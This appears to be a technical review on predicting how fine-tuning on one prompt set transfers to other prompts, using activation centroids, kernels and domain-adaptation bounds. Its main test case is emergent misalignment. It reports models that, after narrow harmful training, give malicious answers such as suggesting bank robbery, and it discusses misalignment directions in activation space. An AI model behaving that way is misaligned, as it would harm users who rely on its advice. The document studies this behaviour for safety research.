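# Predicting training transfer from activations: centroids or whole distributions

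## The prediction task and its parts

Predicting training transfer means forecasting how training a language model on one set of prompts will change its answers to other prompts. One method uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading text. Before training, the developer collects activations for both sets of prompts and measures how close the two collections are. The closer they are, the more the developer expects the answers to the other prompts to change.

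In a typical example of the bad medical advice that Li, Dai and colleagues used as training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a user who has started exercising and taking dietary supplements asks about giving blood. The assistant wrongly replies that both immediately disqualify a donor and that the user must stop them for six months. After training on a few thousand such examples, a model also gives harmful answers to some questions unrelated to medicine, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested a model trained on bad medical advice by sampling eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside the training domain. Of those 1,344 answers, 360 (26.8%) were misaligned. Anyone planning such a training run would like to know in advance which prompts will draw misaligned answers.

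### Activations, layers and the last prompt token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write one layer's work as

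$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term processes the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the token that comes next.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A 50-token prompt in a 64-layer model has 3,200 of them, so a forecaster has to choose which to use. Most of the recent studies use the last token of the prompt. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, this is the only position where the model has had access to the whole prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues add in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that the model's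 own response has not yet influenced the activation there. The usual alternative is to average over all prompt tokens. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried both in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and warn that averaging may keep information from across the prompt but dilute the signal.

There is no standard layer for taking activations. In one seven-billion-parameter model, Kwon and colleagues got their best correlations at layer 16 for harmful advice and at layer 27 for writing in capital letters.

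### Fine-tuning, and what counts as a change

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of prompts and responses. At each token of the response, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compute this loss only on the assistant's responses and mask everything before them. Zhang and colleagues also take no loss on prompts. The model therefore gets no practice in producing the training prompts, only in responding to them.

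Let A be the training set, B an evaluation set, M the model before training and M<sub>A</sub> the model after training on A. Training transfer is then

$$T(A \to B) = \text{score}_B(M_A) - \text{score}_B(M)$$

If a model answers 2% of B harmfully before training and 30% after, the transfer is 28 percentage points. Subtracting the starting rate matters because starting rates differ so much. In the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built, models scored as deceptive in 46% to 70% of the relevant answers before any fine-tuning. They also divide each change by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5 because it covers half of the remaining 40 points.

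The score usually comes from a second language model acting as judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, use the common method. They sample 150 answers to each of eight prompts and have the judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. After they trained a model on a harmless dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, 918 of its 1,200 answers were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. The misalignment rate was therefore 5.9% of coherent answers, or 4.5% of all answers.

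Thresholds like these discard information. If an answer's alignment score drops from 90 to 35, the rate doesn't change, but a drop from 31 to 29 changes it. The wording of the judge's question matters even more. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on risky financial advice with ordinary user questions, and the average scores were near 34 when the judge rated alignment with human values and near 68 when it rated harmlessness. Anyone forecasting "misalignment" therefore has to specify which rating they are predicting. Some behaviors can be measured without a judge, for example by counting the share of answers that name the panda as a favorite animal.

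In the definition of B, a prompt also includes the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question. Kwon and colleagues studied models whose harmful training examples all included an instruction to be a malicious assistant. Without a system prompt, these models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. With the malicious instruction restored, they gave misaligned answers to the same questions 48.1% of the time.

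### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Which prompts will change?" can mean several things, and the answers call for different comparisons.

| Question | Held fixed | What varies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single prompts will change? | Training set A | Individual prompts | A point with a set |
| Which evaluation sets will change? | Training set A | Sets B, C and so on | Two sets |
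| Which training set will cause most change? | Evaluation set B | Candidate training sets | Two sets |

In the medical case above, the forecaster considers one prompt at a time and asks how near its activation lies to the activations of the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a regression from evaluation-prompt activations before training to alignment scores after it, which explained 20% to 50% of the variation across prompts. Fitting this regression requires scores from an already fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the activations hold relevant information but does not forecast a new training run. Reading the prompts may also help a forecaster. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), prompts that a judge model labeled as more susceptible generally showed more misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. An activation measure ought to predict misalignment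 better than such labels do.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made forecasts for whole evaluation sets in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, then measured how each training run shifted behavior on 66 values. In the resulting grid, comparing cells within a row, which has one training value and many evaluation values, addresses the question about evaluation sets, while comparing cells within a column addresses the question about training sets. They report a single correlation over the whole grid, which mixes the two questions.

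In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict from a training set whether it will cause unintended behavior. They average the activations at the last token of each training example, add that average to the activations of the unmodified model, and see how it answers test questions. For data that covertly favored pandas, the method forecast that a Qwen model would name the panda 25.8% of the time, up from 13.4%, and the rate after actual training was 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan, the forecast was 22.0% and the actual rate was 98.4%. For New York City, the forecast was a small rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the actual rate fell to 3.4%. These figures favor the method, because the team tried adding the average at a range of strengths and kept the best result.

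A method that predicts well on single prompts may not be able to choose between training sets. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of several domains, with correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. Only training on the incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Both datasets contain the same questions, so their activations at the last prompt token are identical, and any distance based on those activations is the same for both. Such a distance might rank evaluation prompts perfectly for the harmful dataset, but the forecaster has to use the responses to tell that dataset from the harmless one.

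The distinction between points and sets also limits which tools apply. Measures that compare the spread or shape of two sets suit the two set-level questions, but they need some adapting for the first question because a single prompt has a location and no spread.

### Centroids, distances and correlations

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, four training prompts have activations (1, 1), (1, 3), (5, 3) and (5, 5).

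Their **centroid** is the average in each dimension, (3, 3).

Their **covariance** records how they scatter around it. The first coordinates all miss the centroid by 2, so their average squared deviation, the variance, is 4. For the second coordinates it is 2. The average product of the two deviations is also 2, and because it is positive, prompts that are high on one coordinate tend to be high on the other. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

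$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

**Euclidean distance** is straight-line distance. **Cosine distance** is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The two measures can rank prompts differently. With the centroid at (3, 3), an evaluation prompt at (6, 6) has a Euclidean distance of 4.24 and a cosine distance of 0, because it points in the same direction as the centroid. A prompt at (3, 0) is closer by Euclidean distance, at 3, but farther by cosine distance, at 0.29.

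To check a forecast, researchers correlate the distances with the changes that training actually produced. **Pearson correlation** measures how well a straight line fits the pairs. **Spearman correlation** does the same with ranks in place of values, so it depends only on their order. Suppose four prompts lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the centroid, and their harm scores rise by 90, 20, 10 and 5 points. The increases get smaller at each greater distance, so the Spearman correlation is −1. The Pearson correlation is about −0.86 because the points follow a steep curve rather than a straight line.

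The sign of the correlation depends on whether the study uses a distance or a similarity. Li and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm, and Liu and colleagues report one of 0.45 between similarity and transfer. Both results show some predictive success, but their sizes are not comparable because the first figure comes from averages over bins of prompts. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, which limits how well a symmetric measure, one that gives the same value from A to B as from B to A, can predict it. Liu and colleagues estimated that a symmetric measure could reach at most about 0.89 on their grid. A high correlation also doesn't show how large the change is. If the four harm scores above had risen by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the Spearman correlation would still be −1.

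### Emergent misalignment as the test case

Most of the recent evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then produced it with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, their car-maintenance model suggested robbing a bank. Domingues and colleagues restrict the term to changes that fall outside the training domain and that a loss of capability does not explain. They fine-tuned eight models on the same thirteen datasets and found that the average change, by that standard, ranged from 0.001 of the maximum possible in one model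 to 0.565 in another, with no clear relation to model size. The near-zero result may be partly due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Emergent misalignment is hard to forecast because the topic of the training data is a poor guide to where the harm appears, and a distance that works within one model does not by itself show how much another will change.

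### The families of measures

Centroid distance compares only the averages of two sets of activations. Covariance and subspace measures add information about how far and in which directions each set spreads. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity of pairs within each sample with that of pairs across the two samples. Optimal transport distances measure how far one set of activations must move, at minimum, to match the other. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions overlap, and a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart measures much the same thing. Centered kernel alignment compares two representations of the same list of inputs, such as a model's activations on a set of prompts before and after training.

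Much of the direct comparison between these families comes from older work on domain adaptation, the problem of keeping a model accurate when its test data differ from its training data. The recent language-model studies mostly use centroids, differences between averages, or subspaces. They give some reason to think that activations can be used to predict transfer, but very little evidence on whether whole distributions would predict it better.

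## Why similar activations should lead to similar changes

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a weight change that improves its answer to one prompt also alters its answers to others. How much it alters them depends partly on how similar the prompts' activations are. This effect is easiest to calculate for a single output computed from activations that training does not change.

### One training step on a linear output

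Suppose each prompt has a fixed activation $h$, from which the model computes one number:

$$f = w \cdot h$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights, and $f$ could be the log-odds of a harmful answer (the logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer divided by the probability of a harmless one). Training on A adjusts only $w$. For training prompt $i$, let $\text{error}_i$ be the output minus its target. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta \sum_i \text{error}_i\, h_i$. The output on a new prompt with activation $h'$ therefore changes by

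$$\Delta f(h') = -\eta \sum_i \text{error}_i \,(h_i \cdot h')$$

Each training prompt contributes its error times the dot product of its activation with $h'$ to the change in the new prompt's output. A training prompt therefore moves the new output in the same direction as its own if its activation points the same way as $h'$, and has no effect if its activation is at right angles to $h'$.

If all $n$ training prompts have the same error $e$, the sum becomes $-\eta\, n\, e\,(\mu \cdot h')$, where $\mu$ is the centroid of A. Two training sets of the same size with the same centroid then have the same effect on every new prompt, even if their activations are spread differently. This is the best case for centroid measures, but cosine distance is still not quite right because it ignores length, and a prompt with an activation twice as long changes twice as much.

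If the errors differ between prompts, the centroid is not enough to predict how training changes other outputs. For example, if two training prompts have activations (4, 3) and (4, −3) and errors of −1 and +1, training has to raise the output for the first and lower it for the second. The weights change by $\eta$ times (0, 6). The output for a new prompt at the centroid, (4, 0), does not change, while the output for one at (0, 3) rises by $18\eta$. In general, the weight change is proportional to the average error times the centroid, plus the covariance between errors and activations. This covariance matters when a model is trained to behave badly on some prompts and well on others.

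### Training to the end

Now suppose that training has to move the output by the same amount $r$ on every prompt in A, and that it continues until it finds the best weight change $\Delta w$. "Best" means the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta w \cdot h_i - r)^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights near their starting values. The solution changes the output on a new prompt by

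$$\Delta f(h') = \frac{r\; h'^{\top} S^{-1} \mu}{1 + \mu^{\top} S^{-1} \mu}$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of A with $\lambda$ added to each entry on the diagonal. The denominator is the same for all new prompts, so it affects the size of the changes but not their ranking. The spread of A affects the ranking through $S^{-1}$, which shrinks directions along which the training activations vary a lot and stretches those along which they hardly vary. A direction that varies from prompt to prompt is a poor means of adding the same $r$ to each of them. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the spread, the rescaling disappears and the ranking is again that of $\mu \cdot h'$. The covariance-corrected cosine, a refinement of centroid similarity, uses the same kind of rescaling.

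The effect can be large. The four training prompts in the earlier example had activations (1, 1), (1, 3), (5, 3) and (5, 5), with centroid (3, 3). New prompts with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from that centroid in both Euclidean and cosine distance. With a very small $\lambda$, the prompt at (3, 0) changes by 0 and the prompt at (0, 3) changes by 0.82$r$, because the best solution puts no weight on the first coordinate.

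### The two-cluster example

A second small example sets centroid and shape against each other:

- A, the training set, has activations (4, 3) and (4, −3).
- B has one activation, (4, 0).
- C has activations (3, 3) and (3, −3).

B has the same centroid as A but no spread. C is A moved one unit to the left, so it has the same shape but a different centroid. As before, training has to raise the output by $r$ on both prompts in A.

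A linear learner with a small penalty reaches the weights ($r$/4, 0). Its output rises by $r$ on B and by 0.75$r$ on each prompt in C, so B changes more.

Other learners generalize according to how near two activations are. One common way to measure nearness is a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. With a width of 2, the similarity is 0.88 at a distance of 1, 0.32 at a distance of 3 and 0.01 at a distance of 6. The learner assigns a coefficient to each training prompt, and the change on a new prompt is the sum of those coefficients times the similarities. To raise both prompts in A by exactly $r$, each coefficient has to be 0.989$r$. B lies at distance 3 from both, so it changes by 0.989$r$ × (0.325 + 0.325), or 0.64$r$.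 Each prompt in C lies at distance 1 from one training prompt and about 6 from the other, so it changes by 0.88$r$. Now C changes more.

| Learner | Change on B | Change on C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, small penalty | 1.00$r$ | 0.75$r$ |
| Gaussian kernel, width 2 | 0.64$r$ | 0.88$r$ |
| Gaussian kernel, width 3 | 1.07$r$ | 0.95$r$ |

The right measure therefore depends on how the learner generalizes. Centroid distance ranks B and C correctly for the linear learner but wrongly for the Gaussian learner with width 2. Widening the kernel from 2 to 3 reverses the order again, so a measure that uses the whole distribution can also mislead if it measures nearness differently from the model.

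### From the linear case to a language model

Fine-tuning usually changes weights in many layers of a language model, so the activations change too. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed a step-by-step account of how training on one example influences predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to models that refuse harmless requests. One step of training on prompt $x$ with response $y$ changes the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens after another prompt $x'$ by approximately

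$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the error, the gap between the model's token probabilities and the correct token. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity between the two prompts. It is large when weight changes that move the model's output on $x$ also move its output on $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the model's raw token scores into changes in log-probability. The change is again an error times a similarity. For the linear output above, $\mathcal{K}$ is exactly $h_i \cdot h'$.

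In a full model, $\mathcal{K}$ depends on more than activation similarity. The last weight matrix, which turns the final activation into token scores, contributes the dot product of the two activations it receives. An earlier matrix contributes the similarity between the activations entering it times the similarity between the gradients backpropagated to its output, summed over pairs of token positions. Two prompts can therefore have nearly identical activations at a middle layer and still have little influence on each other, if later layers use those activations differently.

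The formula applies directly to the first token of the response, which the model predicts from its activations at the last prompt token. The model predicts each later token from the prompt plus the response so far, a complication that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* avoids by analyzing only the first token. Prompt activations therefore cover only the beginning of what the model learns from each example. They also omit the errors, which depend on the responses.

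A forecast made before training also assumes that $\mathcal{K}$ stays roughly the same during training, and there is some support for this. $\mathcal{K}$ is nearly constant in sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland validated a weaker condition for language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found $\mathcal{K}$ relatively stable in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Across 14 language-understanding tasks, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) found that fine-tuning often behaves like learning with a fixed kernel if the input includes a meaningful prompt. The paper's theory covers only early training with Adam,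 a standard optimizer. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2025) obtains kernel behavior by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights.

However, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and even change sign as a network passes through stages of learning, and confirms such shifts in a toy model. So activations from before training are probably a better guide to short fine-tuning runs that stay close to the original weights than to long ones that teach the model something new.

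### A bound from domain adaptation

Research on domain adaptation supports the same intuition by a different route, with a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. The classifier sorts inputs into two classes after training on one set, the source, and then has to work on another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier $g$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, for example all linear classifiers, satisfies

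$$\varepsilon_T(g) \le \varepsilon_S(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \varepsilon_{\text{joint}}$$

The target error $\varepsilon_T(g)$ and source error $\varepsilon_S(g)$ are the shares of inputs that $g$ gets wrong in each set.

Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Computing it requires no labels. The proxy A-distance estimates a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.

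The joint error $\varepsilon_{\text{joint}}$ is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sets that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. If it is high, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both sets.

To prove the bound, let $g^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. The error rate of $g$ on the target is at most that of $g^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree there. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

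We can apply this to training transfer by treating the trained behavior as the correct label, so that a low target error means the behavior has transferred to the evaluation set. If a model has learned the behavior on A, and the divergence and joint error are both small, the behavior must appear on the evaluation set too. If the divergence is large, the behavior may or may not transfer. For example, if the source error is 5%, the joint error is 2%, and half the divergence is 0.10 for one evaluation set and 0.40 for another, the bound limits their errors to 17% and 47%. The actual errors could be 15% and 6%, in which case the behavior transfers better to the more distant set. So the bound does not guarantee that behavior transfers better to closer evaluation sets.

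The bound is also loose. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) explains that the divergence depends on the pair of classifiers with the largest gap, which may have little to do with the classifier that training produces. For finite samples, Ben-David and colleagues add a term that grows with the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$. For linear classifiers on activations with 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 prompts from each set and 95% confidence, that term is about 11, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million prompts per set. For language-model activations, the theorem gives a reason to expect a relationship but no usable numerical limit.

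The joint error causes a deeper problem, because measuring it requires labels from the target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which it makes the forecast wrong. The source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. The target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. A classifier that assigns label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. A representation that adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so every distance between their distributions is zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that uses this representation is right on one set wherever it is wrong on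 the other, so its two error rates always add up to 1.

No choice of measure helps here, because the centroid distance, MMD and Wasserstein distance are all zero even though the classifier gets worse on the target as it improves on the source. The same could happen with a language model if its activations at some layer do not separate prompts that call for different behavior.

Later work often uses the bound more freely than the proof allows. In *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Yoo and colleagues (2022) state a related inequality with a general divergence measure and treat the difference in labels as negligible. They list MMD, Wasserstein distance and correlation alignment among the commonly used measures, but an inequality of this kind does not hold for correlation alignment, which compares covariances. A and C in the two-cluster example have the same covariance, so correlation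 alignment gives a distance of zero, yet a classifier with its boundary between them could be perfect on A and wrong on all of C.

### A shift that reaches every prompt

The derivations so far leave out learning through a constant term. Suppose the linear output is $f = w \cdot h + b$, with no penalty on $b$. If every training prompt needs the same increase $r$, the learner can raise $b$ by $r$ without changing $w$. The output then rises by $r$ on every prompt, including all of B and C, so distance from the training set doesn't predict how much the output changes. Even without an explicit constant, much of the change is the same on every prompt if all activations share a large common component, because every dot product $h_i \cdot h'$ then includes that component's squared length.

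Narrow fine-tuning appears to have a similar effect on language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference reflected the fine-tuning data even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they added a scaled-up copy of this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started promoting high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to such results identified the general subject of the training for 30 of the 33 models. An agent without them did so for only 39%, even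 with ten times as many questions to the models.

Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. All the training examples share some subject matter, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took models trained on false facts and replaced the part of the activation along the average difference with its value in the original model. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It also made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary text, which is what we would expect from overfitting. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than when they made the same replacement along comparison directions.

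Misalignment also has a component that different fine-tuned models share. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* found a direction that makes a normal chat model misaligned when added to its activations. Removing the direction found in one fine-tuned model also reduces misalignment in models trained on other datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes related work as finding that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than one confined to the training task.

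A shared shift like this could seriously weaken a distance-based forecast. If it accounts for most of the change, little is left to vary with distance, and noise from sampling and judging can hide that remainder, even though adding the same amount to every prompt's change does not by itself alter the correlation with distance. Harm rates can still vary a lot between prompts because their starting rates differ. If training adds 2 to the log-odds of a harmful answer everywhere, a prompt with a 2% starting rate goes to 13% and one with a 50% starting rate goes to 88%. Distance could predict this pattern only if it happened to track the starting rates, and then the starting rates would be the better predictor.

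Several results suggest that the shift is only part of what training changes. An average over 10,000 texts shows what their changes have in common, but not how much the change in each text differs from that average. The shift also depends on the training data being narrow. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of it after general chat training, and mixing in unrelated web text greatly reduced it in the models trained on false facts. When they mixed ordinary chat data into the harmful datasets, the shift shrank but the misalignment persisted, so the two are at least partly separate.

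There is also direct evidence that the changes depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that they shifted in moderately to highly similar ways on training and evaluation prompts. At the last prompt token, the shifts were more similar when the two sets' original activations occupied more similar subspaces. The correlation Li and colleagues found between distance and harm is also consistent with a change that weakens with distance from the training data, although differences in starting rates could explain part of that correlation.

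## Centroid distance: how it is computed and how well it predicts

Centroid distance requires only the untrained model and the two prompt sets. The forecaster runs the model on every prompt in A, records the activation at one layer and one token position, and averages these vectors to get the centroid $\mu_A$. The forecaster then runs the same model on each evaluation prompt and compares its activation $h'$, from the same layer and position, with $\mu_A$. The usual comparisons are cosine distance and Euclidean distance:

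$$d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h' \cdot \mu_A}{\lVert h' \rVert\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{Euc}} = \lVert h' - \mu_A \rVert$$

The forecast is that the prompts with the smallest distances will change most.

A centroid can be estimated from fairly few prompts. If single activations typically lie a distance $s$ from the true centroid, an average over $n$ random prompts typically misses it by $s/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 prompts reduce the error to a tenth of $s$. Wang and colleagues needed far fewer for their *From Data to Behavior* method, which adds the average activation of a training set to an untrained model's activations. For the data that covertly favored Ronald Reagan, an average over four examples raised the rate at which the model named him from 9.4% to 15.6%. An average over 256 examples, added at the same strength, raised it to 16.6%.

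In the earlier linear example, when every training prompt had the same error, one step of training changed a new prompt's output in proportion to the dot product $h' \cdot \mu_A$. Euclidean distance contains the same dot product:

$$\lVert h' - \mu_A \rVert^2 = \lVert h' \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 - 2\, h' \cdot \mu_A$$

The dot product and the two distances rank the prompts identically if all the evaluation activations have the same length, but the rankings can differ otherwise.

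The forecaster can compare the centroid of a whole evaluation set with that of A. In the two-cluster example, A and B both have the centroid (4, 0), and C has (3, 0). All three centroids point in the same direction, so the cosine distance from A is 0 for both B and C. The Euclidean distance from A is 0 for B and 1 for C.

Averaging the distances of individual prompts from A's centroid, (4, 0), gives a different answer. Each prompt in C is 3.16 from that centroid. The squared distance is 10, of which 1 comes from the gap between the two centroids and 9 from C's own spread. The average distance is 3 for the training prompts and 0 for B, so by this measure B is closer to the training set than the training prompts are.

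Cosine distance also depends on the position of the origin. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations in several older models and found a shared offset in all of them, large in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and smaller in Llama 2. Such an offset pushes every cosine toward 1. Subtracting the average activation of ordinary text removes the offset but can change the results. If that average were (3.5, 0) in the two-cluster example, the centroids of A and B would become (0.5, 0) and C's would become (−0.5, 0). The cosine distance from A to C would go from 0 to 2, the largest possible value, while the Euclidean distance would still be 1.

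### Harm after training falls with distance

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of centroid distance on emergent misalignment. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four harmful datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They trained 12 of the 24 possible pairs of model and dataset.

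Their evaluation prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. They drew 2,000 prompts at random and had a small Qwen model, instructed to be evil, answer each one. To ensure that each prompt could have a harmful answer, they kept only the 822 whose answers a judge model scored above 50 on a 0–100 scale of evilness. They then measured each prompt's cosine distance from the training centroid, using activations from a middle layer of the model before fine-tuning, at the last prompt token. Each fine-tuned model gave one answer to each prompt, and GPT-5.4 scored it for evilness.

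The correlations were calculated by sorting the prompts by distance, dividing them into equal bins of at most 20, and averaging the scores in each bin. Across the 12 pairs, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 (Spearman) and −0.72 (Pearson). With answers from the untrained models, the figures were −0.07 and −0.10. The negative correlation also appeared in two of OpenAI's open-weight models, although it was weaker in the larger one after training on insecure code, possibly because that model gave few harmful answers.

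### Other explanations for the correlation

The near-zero correlation before training is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that prompts near the training data already drew more harmful answers. But starting rates could still have differed by amounts too small for the judge to detect, and an equal shift in log-odds can make such differences large. For example, adding 4 to the log-odds raises a starting rate of 0.1% to 5% and a starting rate of 2% to 53%.

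Li and colleagues produced harmful answers from four models by training them on insecure code, by instructing the untrained models to be evil, and by showing the untrained models eight examples of evil answers. They designed this comparison to test whether emergent misalignment amounts to adopting an evil persona, but it also helps test whether nearby prompts simply lend themselves to harmful answers. If they do, they should draw more harmful answers in all three cases. The table gives the Spearman correlations between distance and evilness on the full set of 2,000 prompts.

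| Source of harm | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

Only training gives a strong negative correlation between distance and harm in every model. In Olmo, however, distance predicted harm under the evil system prompt as well as it did after training. For that model, the nearby prompts may just be easier to answer harmfully.

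Another possible explanation is that open-ended prompts give the model more chances to say something harmful. "Write me a poem", for example, allows many more answers than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, more open-ended prompts lay much closer to the training centroid, probably because these datasets consist of people asking for advice. Insecure code showed no strong relationship of this kind, so open-endedness cannot explain the first row of the table.

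In the three advice datasets, open-endedness could explain much of the correlation between distance and harm. Suppose distance has a correlation of −0.24 with harm and −0.5 with open-endedness, and open-endedness has a correlation of 0.45 with harm. Among prompts of equal open-endedness, the correlation between distance and harm would be only −0.02. Calculating this partial correlation from the real scores would show how much of the relationship is due to distance itself.

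The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote two datasets as code while keeping the content, and rewrote the insecure code dataset as advice. For example, in the original dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, the assistant answers a question about taste in music by praising out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite music, and the function returns the same sentence. In all the models and datasets they tested, the code format produced less misalignment than the advice format, by 52.5% on average. In activation space, the code-format datasets lay far from the medical, financial and sports datasets, which formed a tight cluster. If the code-format datasets also lie farther from the evaluation questions, the lower misalignment is consistent with the distance account. This is one of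 the few tests that vary the training set while keeping its content fixed. But rewriting a dataset changes the form of the responses as well as the prompts, so the difference may not be due to distance between prompts.

Training sets that lie close together also seem to change a model in similar ways. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues computed a misalignment direction from differences between average activations. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. Earlier work found a shared direction in emergently misaligned models, which may therefore be common only to models with similar training data.

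### What averaging does to the correlation

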